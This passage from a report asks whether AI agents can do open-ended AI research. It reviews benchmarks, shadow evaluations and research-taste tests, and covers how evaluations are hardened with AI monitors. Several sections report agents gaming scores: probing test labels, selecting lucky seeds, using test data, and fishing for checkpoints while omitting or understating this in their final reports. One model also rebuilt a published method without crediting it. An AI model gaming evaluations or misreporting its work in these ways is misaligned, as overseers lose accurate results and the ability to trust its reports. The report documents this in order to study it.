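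The weak-to-strong agents also combined existing parts. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a pattern inside the student that separates true answers from false ones and uses it to select which of the teacher's labels to trust. It then tries small random changes to the student's parameters and shifts them in the directions that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the two options swap places. Researchers had used each part before, but few would have thought to combine them this way.

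In the August study, a language model judge rated the novelty of the methods. For sycophancy, the winning method scored 39 and the human ideas scored 36. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard proposals that the judge found too familiar, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66, and the more novel methods sometimes performed better. A language model's ratings are a rough measure of novelty, but this result differs from Prime Intellect's failed novelty check, perhaps because fewer people have worked on fixing these faults than on speeding up small language models.

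None of these changes replaced the framework the agents started with. The rules of the optimizer competition would have forbidden it, and most of the other experiments allowed only half an hour on one chip, or a few hours, which would have been too little to show that a new framework was worth having.

### Gaming the score

A search finds whatever raises the score, whether or not it is what the researchers wanted. The weak-to-strong agents never saw the correct labels for the test, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR for each submission. Some agents recovered labels by trying each possible answer for a test example they were unsure about, leaving every other prediction unchanged, and keeping the answer that scored higher. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to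 train the next generation.

On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could judge answers without using the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which would also have made honest progress very slow. The researchers therefore relied on entirely new datasets to check the methods.

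Scores can mislead even when no agent cheats. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be about 5 points too high, because it comes from the luckiest measurement. The agents' result in the August study includes some of this bias, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The usual reply is that researchers can build better evaluators, and the later experiments support it. The August agents submitted trained models rather than lists of predictions, and had no access to the test examples. A second AI system read their code before each run. The researchers caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others had secretly used test data. Prime Intellect had seen earlier agents abuse repeated sampling,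 so it required eight training runs from fixed random starting points for every record. An hourly AI monitor then found no cheating across hundreds of reports. *EdgeBench* also keeps its final tests on a separate system that agents can't inspect.

These counts include only detected cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation leaves an agent with mostly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because it removes the ones they do catch. The same applies to any check that agents can learn to pass.

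A larger search also needs a better evaluator. Suppose one proposal in a thousand exploits an unnoticed flaw in the evaluator and outscores every proposal that doesn't. The chance that at least one of 150 proposals exploits the flaw is 1 − 0.999^150, or 14%. With 5,000 proposals, it is over 99%. Even if only one proposal in ten thousand exploited the flaw, the chance with 5,000 would be 39%. A laboratory with a hundred thousand agents and enough chips would reach 5,000 proposals within minutes, so the quality of its evaluators could limit its progress before the supply of ideas did.

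Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Evaluation may be manageable when the goal is faster training, because the loss on unseen text is hard to fake and easy to remeasure. Many other research goals have no comparable measure, and Karpathy doubts that the gains will carry over to them. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he told an interviewer, according to The Decoder.

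## What happens when the question is open or the idea must be new?

A researcher who asks why language models take on different personalities has no loss to minimize. She has to decide what would count as an answer, which experiments could provide one, and when to give up on an approach. Agents have done much worse at this kind of work than at improving a clearly defined score.

### Papers that passed peer review

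In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI sent three papers by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The paper reported that a training technique had not helped, and the workshop specialised in negative results. The same year, the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. The paper described a program that searches for conversations that make a chatbot break its rules, so there was a fairly clear way to score it, by the share of attempts that work.

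Most developers don't say how many papers failed, but *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of six AI agents. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors.

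An acceptance is also partly luck. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. One accepted paper therefore shows that a system can sometimes satisfy reviewers, but not how often it does good research.

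### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who knew the subject much better. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and asked those researchers to grade the results. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up.

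One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted separately by changing the model's parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for neural networks that make predictions from tables, such as medical records. These networks give no warning when new data differ so much from the old data that accuracy falls. The alarm had to detect such a fall without seeing the right answers, ignore harmless changes, and use a distinctive property of this kind of network.

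Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus a budget for chips. It had internet access and six days to work, including a one-day extension. It could also start helper agents and have AI systems review its drafts.

The researchers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents did much better at the engineering. Without human help, they surveyed the literature, fixed crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original researchers had started with, and the personality paper got 3 out of 4 for originality.

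They ran into trouble when they tested those hypotheses. In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first method, and it never tried the other two. In the alarm project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then spent the rest of its time arguing that no signal inside the network could support a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own alternative, an alarm that used no signals from inside the network, scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

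Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither fundamentally changed direction after roughly the first ten hours. They could have given the question to a helper agent with no information about the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

The agents should have seen the problem from their AI reviewer's feedback. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, for instance that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits. But the agents gave the serious objections about the same weight as the many minor ones, and responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

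Kirgis and colleagues point out that these AI reviews haven't been shown to give open research a clear score that agents could optimise. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents also stopped with most of their budget for the model unspent. One had used just over a third and the other about 40%, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Both ignored instructions about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

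To check whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the company's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying one hypothesis after another, and had little left by the time it tested a candidate at larger scale. It did find a dataset with a real change in it, but again produced a negative result and no new method.

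### How much can two papers show?

Two questions can't represent all of AI research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. That could explain slightly low grades, but probably not a 1 and a 2, especially since the agents' own reviewer also rejected every draft.

Some features of the experiment may have hurt the agents' performance. They had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. A software fault forced one run to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory. The agents also had less time than the original researchers, who had months. Extra days would probably not have helped much, because the agents changed course so little in the time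 they had. A better way of organising the work might have helped more.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Before the experiment, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

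### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training technique. The task required a new idea, but the result could still be scored numerically. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

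Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye credited it with only 15% of the gain when training times were similar. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the luckiest one. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye excluded the resulting gains.

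Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating, and in their test Sol honestly reported a negative result. Perhaps agents are more likely to cheat when they have a score to beat, although the tasks and software also differed. If so, adding a score to an open question could encourage agents to mislead as well as to persist.

Epoch AI's comparison sets a higher bar than it seems to, because SDPO is a published success and most attempts to invent a training method fail. Suppose that only one in twenty skilled human teams with this budget would have found something as good. Two equally capable agents would then both fail about 90% of the time. The test shows that these agents can't reliably match a good published idea, but it can't show how far behind people they are, because no human teams attempted the same task. Fable 5's results may also understate what current AI can do,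 since according to Kirgis and colleagues Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

Owen and Bye also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but dropped it after several bad results. They then gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the published result.

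Tests like this go out of date quickly. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) presents a similar test built from five conference papers, which provides the data and comparison methods but withholds each paper's own method. Once a model has learned about those papers in training, a good score may mean that it remembered the method instead of inventing one. Shadow evaluations avoid this problem, but they need new unpublished papers and researchers willing to spend days grading.

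### New results in mathematics

Recent results in mathematics suggest that AI systems can have new ideas. In August 2026 the company Cognizant announced in *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* that an agent built on Claude had improved a 2011 record for placing 27 circles in a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent wasn't given a method. It repeatedly rewrote its own program and raised the sum from 2.68535 to 2.68598, an increase of 0.023%.

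Anyone can check the answer. If circle i has its centre at (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i, every pair of circles must satisfy

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)²

There are 351 pairs of circles to compare, and another 108 comparisons show whether each circle stays inside the square. A computer makes all these comparisons in a fraction of a second. The result is new, but it looks more like AlphaEvolve's discoveries than a new way of thinking about circles.

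Proofs are a better test of creativity. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small program check that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so persuasive writing can't hide a gap. The rest depend on human checking, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors.

A proof checker makes mathematics unusually favourable for AI. A model can try an enormous number of arguments and discard the bad ones using very little compute, and developers can use the checker's results to train it. Testing an idea about training a language model takes far more compute and gives a noisier result. If one fair test takes 30 chip-hours, an agent with Epoch AI's budget can run only 100 tests, and some of the results will be wrong by chance. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a result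 may also fail to hold for larger models.

But the checker only tests whether a proof is valid. It provides no measure of progress on an unfinished argument, as a falling loss does in training. To prove something difficult, a model needs some sense of which intermediate steps are worth proving. Success on hard open problems is therefore evidence that AI systems can have good ideas and choose among them, at least in mathematics.

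The checker can't test whether a theorem is interesting, whether its formal version expresses what people meant, or whether it is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but the solutions weren't new. A list of successes also doesn't show the success rate unless the developers report how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

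How much mathematical ability helps AI research depends on the kind of idea. Muon came partly from mathematics, and a model that is good at proofs might find similar methods. But SELU's proofs did not make it work in transformers. In AI research, someone has to notice when a proof's assumptions don't match a real network, and no proof checker can do that. AI systems' success in mathematics weakens the claim that they can only repeat what they have read, but it doesn't show whether they can frame a vague question well or design an experiment that answers it.

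### Ideas, judgement or persistence?

Agents could fail at open research because they lack ideas, judge ideas badly, or give up too soon. A laboratory could supply a few human ideas in the first case, have people choose among the agents' proposals in the second, and simply make the agents continue in the third.

In the shadow evaluations, the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the experts. The agents ran short of ideas later, when those hypotheses failed and they needed a different way of looking at the problem. Epoch AI's agents also mostly reused known methods when they had to produce something new, as Prime Intellect's agents had in the optimizer competition.

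But more ideas would not have been enough. Epoch AI's agents fell short even when they had the paper, and Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work. It may have misjudged the method, or implemented it too badly to test it fairly. As DeepScientist's coding errors showed, bad execution can easily be mistaken for a lack of good ideas.

Poor judgement explains more of what Kirgis and colleagues saw. The agents rejected hypotheses because of weak experiments, treated serious and trivial criticism alike, and drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failures. Small tests are especially likely to mislead an agent that accepts the result without question. Suppose a method raises the average score by 1 point, but each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agent runs the new method and the old one once each, the better method will look worse 36% of the time.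 If it compares the averages of 16 runs of each, this falls to 8%. The agents had money left to repeat their experiments but didn't recognise that they needed to.

Stopping early did some harm, but it can't be the main cause, because Sol used its whole budget and failed in much the same way. In the personality project, the agent used the extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed decisively. By contrast, Fable 5 kept improving for more than a week in the optimizer competition. Agents seem to persist more usefully when they can see their progress after each attempt.

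Persistence also helps only if an agent learns from its failures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues report that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8, did not improve even after 30 attempts with a notepad for recording lessons. On *EdgeBench*, however, agents did benefit from earlier attempts, so this weakness depends on the task.

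The people who ran the shadow evaluations disagree about why the agents failed. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early beliefs and could not use feedback. The logs fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish between them by giving the same question to two groups of agents. One group would get a new human hypothesis after each failure, and the other would have to restart with no memory of its earlier conclusions. If restarting alone helped, it would mean that the agents already had enough ideas.

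These results may not last long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Tasks that short usually belong to a project whose direction someone has already chosen. In November, Epoch AI tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work. Neither met its standard for an employee, according to its list of recent publications, *Our latest work* (2026), though the test covered office work more than invention. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with more papers and stronger models.

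Accounts from OpenAI staff suggest that people still supply most of the new ideas. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how staff explained the origins of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, although AI systems had helped carry them out. Researchers working on the main training run said they had developed some solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. People may exaggerate their own part in a success, and outsiders can't check these accounts. But if even one of those suggestions was as important as the researcher believed, agents are already contributing some of the ideas behind a leading model, even though they can't yet run an open project alone.

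## Can research taste be measured, and do AI systems have it?

Much of what the agents lacked in the shadow evaluations was research taste, which lies between insight and search. Taste determines which experiments a laboratory chooses to run and how much it learns from each one, so it multiplies the value of the computing power available for experiments. It doesn't supply new ideas or increase the number of tests the laboratory can run.

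Research taste includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The Chinchilla paper's correction of earlier scaling laws took all three skills. Kaplan and colleagues, who published the earlier laws, had chosen the same problem but designed their experiments less well. A researcher can be good at choosing problems and bad at designing experiments, so a test of one skill may reveal little about the others.

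### Reaching the same result with less computing power

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret results once someone else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built eight new AI research tasks and keep them unpublished so that models can't learn the answers in training. The tasks include selecting training text, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts.

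An example they left out of the test shows the format. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) from raw web pages in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's average loss on cleaner text, with every language counting equally. But the raw text has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how strictly to filter the rest.

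To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never writes or sees code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the numbers. It may not suggest ideas or interpret results, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, or after 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

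Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each task, worked under the same limits with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. Twenty models then made six attempts at each task, except that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight.

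The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (computing power the expert needs to reach a score) / (computing power the model needs to reach it)

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model takes to reach it. If the expert finishes a 40-hour run with a score that the model reaches in 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model takes 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. This comparison works badly for models far from the experts' level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the earliest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, and convert the results to the experts' scale.

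| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 did best, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The intervals for Opus 5, Astra and Fable 5.1 all include 1, so these models may be no better than the experts. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The difference was mostly due to the expert's salary.

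Comparing the models' average performance with the best human attempt puts the models at a disadvantage. But only about three experts attempted each task, and the confidence intervals treat their results as fixed. A different group of experts could have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline.

### Why final scores show no acceleration

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. At the earlier rate, GPT-5.2's multiplier of 0.28 would have grown to only about 0.45 over the following nine months.

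Final scores show no such break. Jaffe and Sherburn rescale them so that a deliberately poor solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. They ignore how long the model took. On this measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months.

This is probably because progress slows down within a run. Suppose an expert's score is 0.2 after one hour, 0.4 after two, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A weak model that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles both its final score and its compute multiplier. A strong model that improves from 0.9 to 1.0 also doubles its compute multiplier, from 0.5 to 1, but its final score rises by only 11%.

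The results fit this explanation. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about 9-fold and the final score about 3-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another 8-fold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold. A ceiling on the scores is a less likely cause, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to allow results far better than the experts'. The statistical test may also have missed a modest acceleration. The most likely date for a break in the final scores was the same day in December 2025, but the evidence for a break was not statistically significant.

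The three-month doubling therefore describes how quickly models reach results that experts can also reach. The models' best results are improving much more slowly. A laboratory would care most about the multiplier if it wants known kinds of improvement sooner, and more about the final score if it needs a result its staff could not achieve.

### How the models spend their experiments

In the transcripts, experts still judged evidence better in some respects. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

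A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to spend computing power running it. To test this skill, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the scores that came before each one, and asked them to predict the next score. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the maximum accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030, which is slow compared with the growth of the compute multiplier.

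More reasoning also seems to help. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results. It began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely. It used computing power for experiments 1.38 times as efficiently, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance, but if it is real, laboratories can improve a system's research taste somewhat by paying for more reasoning.

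### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Choosing between research proposals is closer to choosing a problem, but there is no obvious way to score the choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence.

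Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance.

Even Fable 5's 60% may be luck. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60%. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same 12 points when it had to rate one proposal at a time.

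Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals addressed the same question. Models often judged the proposals in those 18 pairs by how well they answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs improved by 17 points. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a habit that developers can correct.

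The 77% figure makes the human standard look more solid than it is. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed on just 53% of pairs. They often disagreed because they expected different experimental results or weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The final pairs are the ones on which they were most likely to agree. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model would lose points for choosing a good idea that the researchers had underrated.

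Citations provide a standard that doesn't depend on a panel's opinions. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months, to rank 38 papers on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in language models. Models read a description of each paper's main idea, without the results, and recommended one project from each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly, even when told that only citation velocity mattered.

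No people took the test, so the results can't show whether models are worse than researchers. Citations also depend on the authors' reputation and access to computing power. Every paper in the sample had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test can't show whether a model recognises ideas that will fail. All three models came out before the acceleration that Jaffe and Sherburn found.

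### Choosing the next step

Most research judgements are smaller than choosing between two projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes research as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Anthropic has compared its models with its staff on such decisions, including what to check when a training run keeps crashing.

Saanya Ojha reports in *The Capitalist's Conscience* that Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model then compared each answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

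Selecting moments when the researcher did badly makes the models look better by comparison. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and each independently takes a bad step 20% of the time. If the test uses only the researcher's bad steps, the model will take a good step, and so win, in 80% of cases. A model that wins 64% of such comparisons could therefore be worse than the researcher overall.

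The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the models were tested on the same situations. It is about twice the standard error for samples of this size. But the judge may prefer reasoning like its own, and newer Claude models may reason more like the judge. The test also doesn't measure whether a model could choose a long series of steps well enough to finish an investigation.

### Is optimising a metric a form of taste?

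One could object that TasteVal measures the ability to optimise a metric, not research taste. Every task has a clear score, which the Researcher can see after each attempt. In open-ended research, part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure and whether a better number would mean anything.

Two of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments bear on this objection. In the first, they hid the scoring rule and validation data for four tasks. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score as they worked. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often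 predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing a good measure is part of research taste, and the newer model, Opus 5, seems to have done it better here.

In the second experiment, a language model compared 540 final submissions with the published literature. Most submissions from the weaker runs tuned an existing recipe, and most from the stronger runs combined known components. A few altered a component, but none contained a new one. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% had altered components. The experts therefore produced no new components either, which weakens the objection. The lack of invention may be due as much to the tasks and the 40-hour limit as to the models.

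Jaffe and Sherburn claim that TasteVal measures only the "experimental component" of taste, and they acknowledge that it leaves out a significant part, picking problems worth solving. Even with a clear score, judgement matters when experiments are scarce. GPT-4 proposed about 85 experiments per run and reached about a fifth of the expert's final score, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and beat the expert. An experiment can include several training runs, but every model had the same limit on computing power, so the stronger models must have used it more wisely.

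The objection is much stronger against treating 2.3 as a measure of research taste in general. Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts with a multiplier of 0.84, yet it wrote the papers that earned 1 and 2 out of 6 in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5 beat the expert baseline, though not significantly, but was near chance at judging safety proposals. These tests differ in many ways, but one obvious difference is that only TasteVal gave the models a reliable score to work towards.

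In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguished easy-to-verify research taste from the hard-to-verify kind. They were unsure whether training a model on one hard-to-verify benchmark would improve it on others, and thought models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy. If such transfer is hard, rapid progress on TasteVal could continue for some time without much improvement in open research.

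### Choosing problems

Only TasteVal has compared models with experts by running the experiments that each proposed. It measures design and interpretation together, so a model with a high multiplier may choose better experiments, learn more from each one, or both. Researchers have assessed the choice of problems only through opinions about proposals and citation counts for published papers. Both methods use candidates that somebody had already written down, so neither tests the ability to notice a problem that no one has thought to study.

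A proper test would require carrying out the projects a model rejects as well as the ones it picks, which would be expensive. The human proposals used as seeds for TASTE were for four-month projects with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 a month for computing. The 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals. If each proposal were for a project that size, completing them all would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million in computing. Agents could do the work for less, but when a project failed, it would be hard to tell whether the idea was bad or the agent had carried it out badly.

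## How far can more attempts replace better ideas?

A laboratory whose agents have little research taste could try to compensate by running more experiments. To work out how many more it would need, we can model each attempt as drawing an idea at random and testing it to find out how good it is. The laboratory keeps the best idea so far.

### The best of many draws

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, most ideas are close to average and very good ones are extremely rare. If F(x) is the chance that one idea is no better than x, the chance that none of n independent ideas is better than x is F(x)^n, which lets us calculate the average quality of the best one. On average, the best of 100 ideas is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. The second hundredfold increase in attempts therefore improves the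 best idea by less than the first.

New records become rarer under any distribution. After n independent draws, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of beating them all, because each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. On average, 100 attempts therefore set about five records, and the next 9,900 set fewer than five more. The distribution does affect how much each record improves on the last.

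In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's value exceeds x is x^(−β), for any x above 1. When β is 2, one idea in 4 has a value above 2, one in 16 above 4, and one in 64 above 8. Economists call this a heavy tail because very large values are rare, but not extremely rare. A typical new record is 41% better than the old one, however good the old one was.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) derives how the best of K draws grows with K under many distributions. Four are shown here, with constants omitted from the formulas, along with the median result for 100 and 10,000 draws.

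| Distribution of quality | Growth of the best draw | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | √(log K) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | log K | 5.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is normal, with standard deviation 1) | exp(√(log K)) | 11.7 | 45 | 3.9 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | K^(1/2) | 12.0 | 120 | 10 |

Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so it is natural to assume that the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve. Suppose the logarithm has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical change helps or hurts by about 5%. The best of 100 changes would then give a 1.13-fold gain, and the best of 10,000 a 1.21-fold gain. Under these assumptions, a laboratory would have to try nearly 10,000 ideas to find one as good as the change in the rescaling example.

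### Keeping more than one idea

The lottery has a single winner, which fits the case of choosing an optimizer because a training run normally needs only one. But a language model has many parts, and a laboratory can improve each of them.

Believers in trial and error can reasonably say that the single-winner lottery leaves out their main argument, which is that small gains multiply. For example, a laboratory might have 10,000 attempts to divide among 100 independent parts, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 for changes to each. Spending every attempt on one part gives a 1.04-fold gain, while spending 100 on each part gives a combined gain of about 12-fold.

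Further attempts still bring diminishing returns once the laboratory has searched every part. With 10,000 attempts on each part, a million in all, the gain rises from 12-fold to 47-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a hundred times the effort increases progress by about half. Real gains also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so both figures are too high. To keep up its earlier pace, the laboratory needs new parts to search, which a new framework can provide.

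### Growth from random draws

Economists have used the same lottery model to explain technological progress. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) sets out to explain why the number of research scientists and engineers in American industry had grown dramatically while patents per year stayed roughly flat and productivity kept rising. In the model, researchers draw techniques from distributions that never change, and they patent a technique if it beats the best one known for that product. As the best technique improves, each new patent takes more draws.

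A constant flow of patents can sustain steady percentage growth in productivity only if the average patent is a constant percentage improvement. Kortum showed that this requires the quality of new ideas to follow a Pareto distribution. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of the total number of attempts, divided by the Pareto exponent β. If β is 2 and the total grows by 10% a year, productivity grows by 5% a year. Under a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, the same growth in attempts would raise productivity by a smaller percentage each year.

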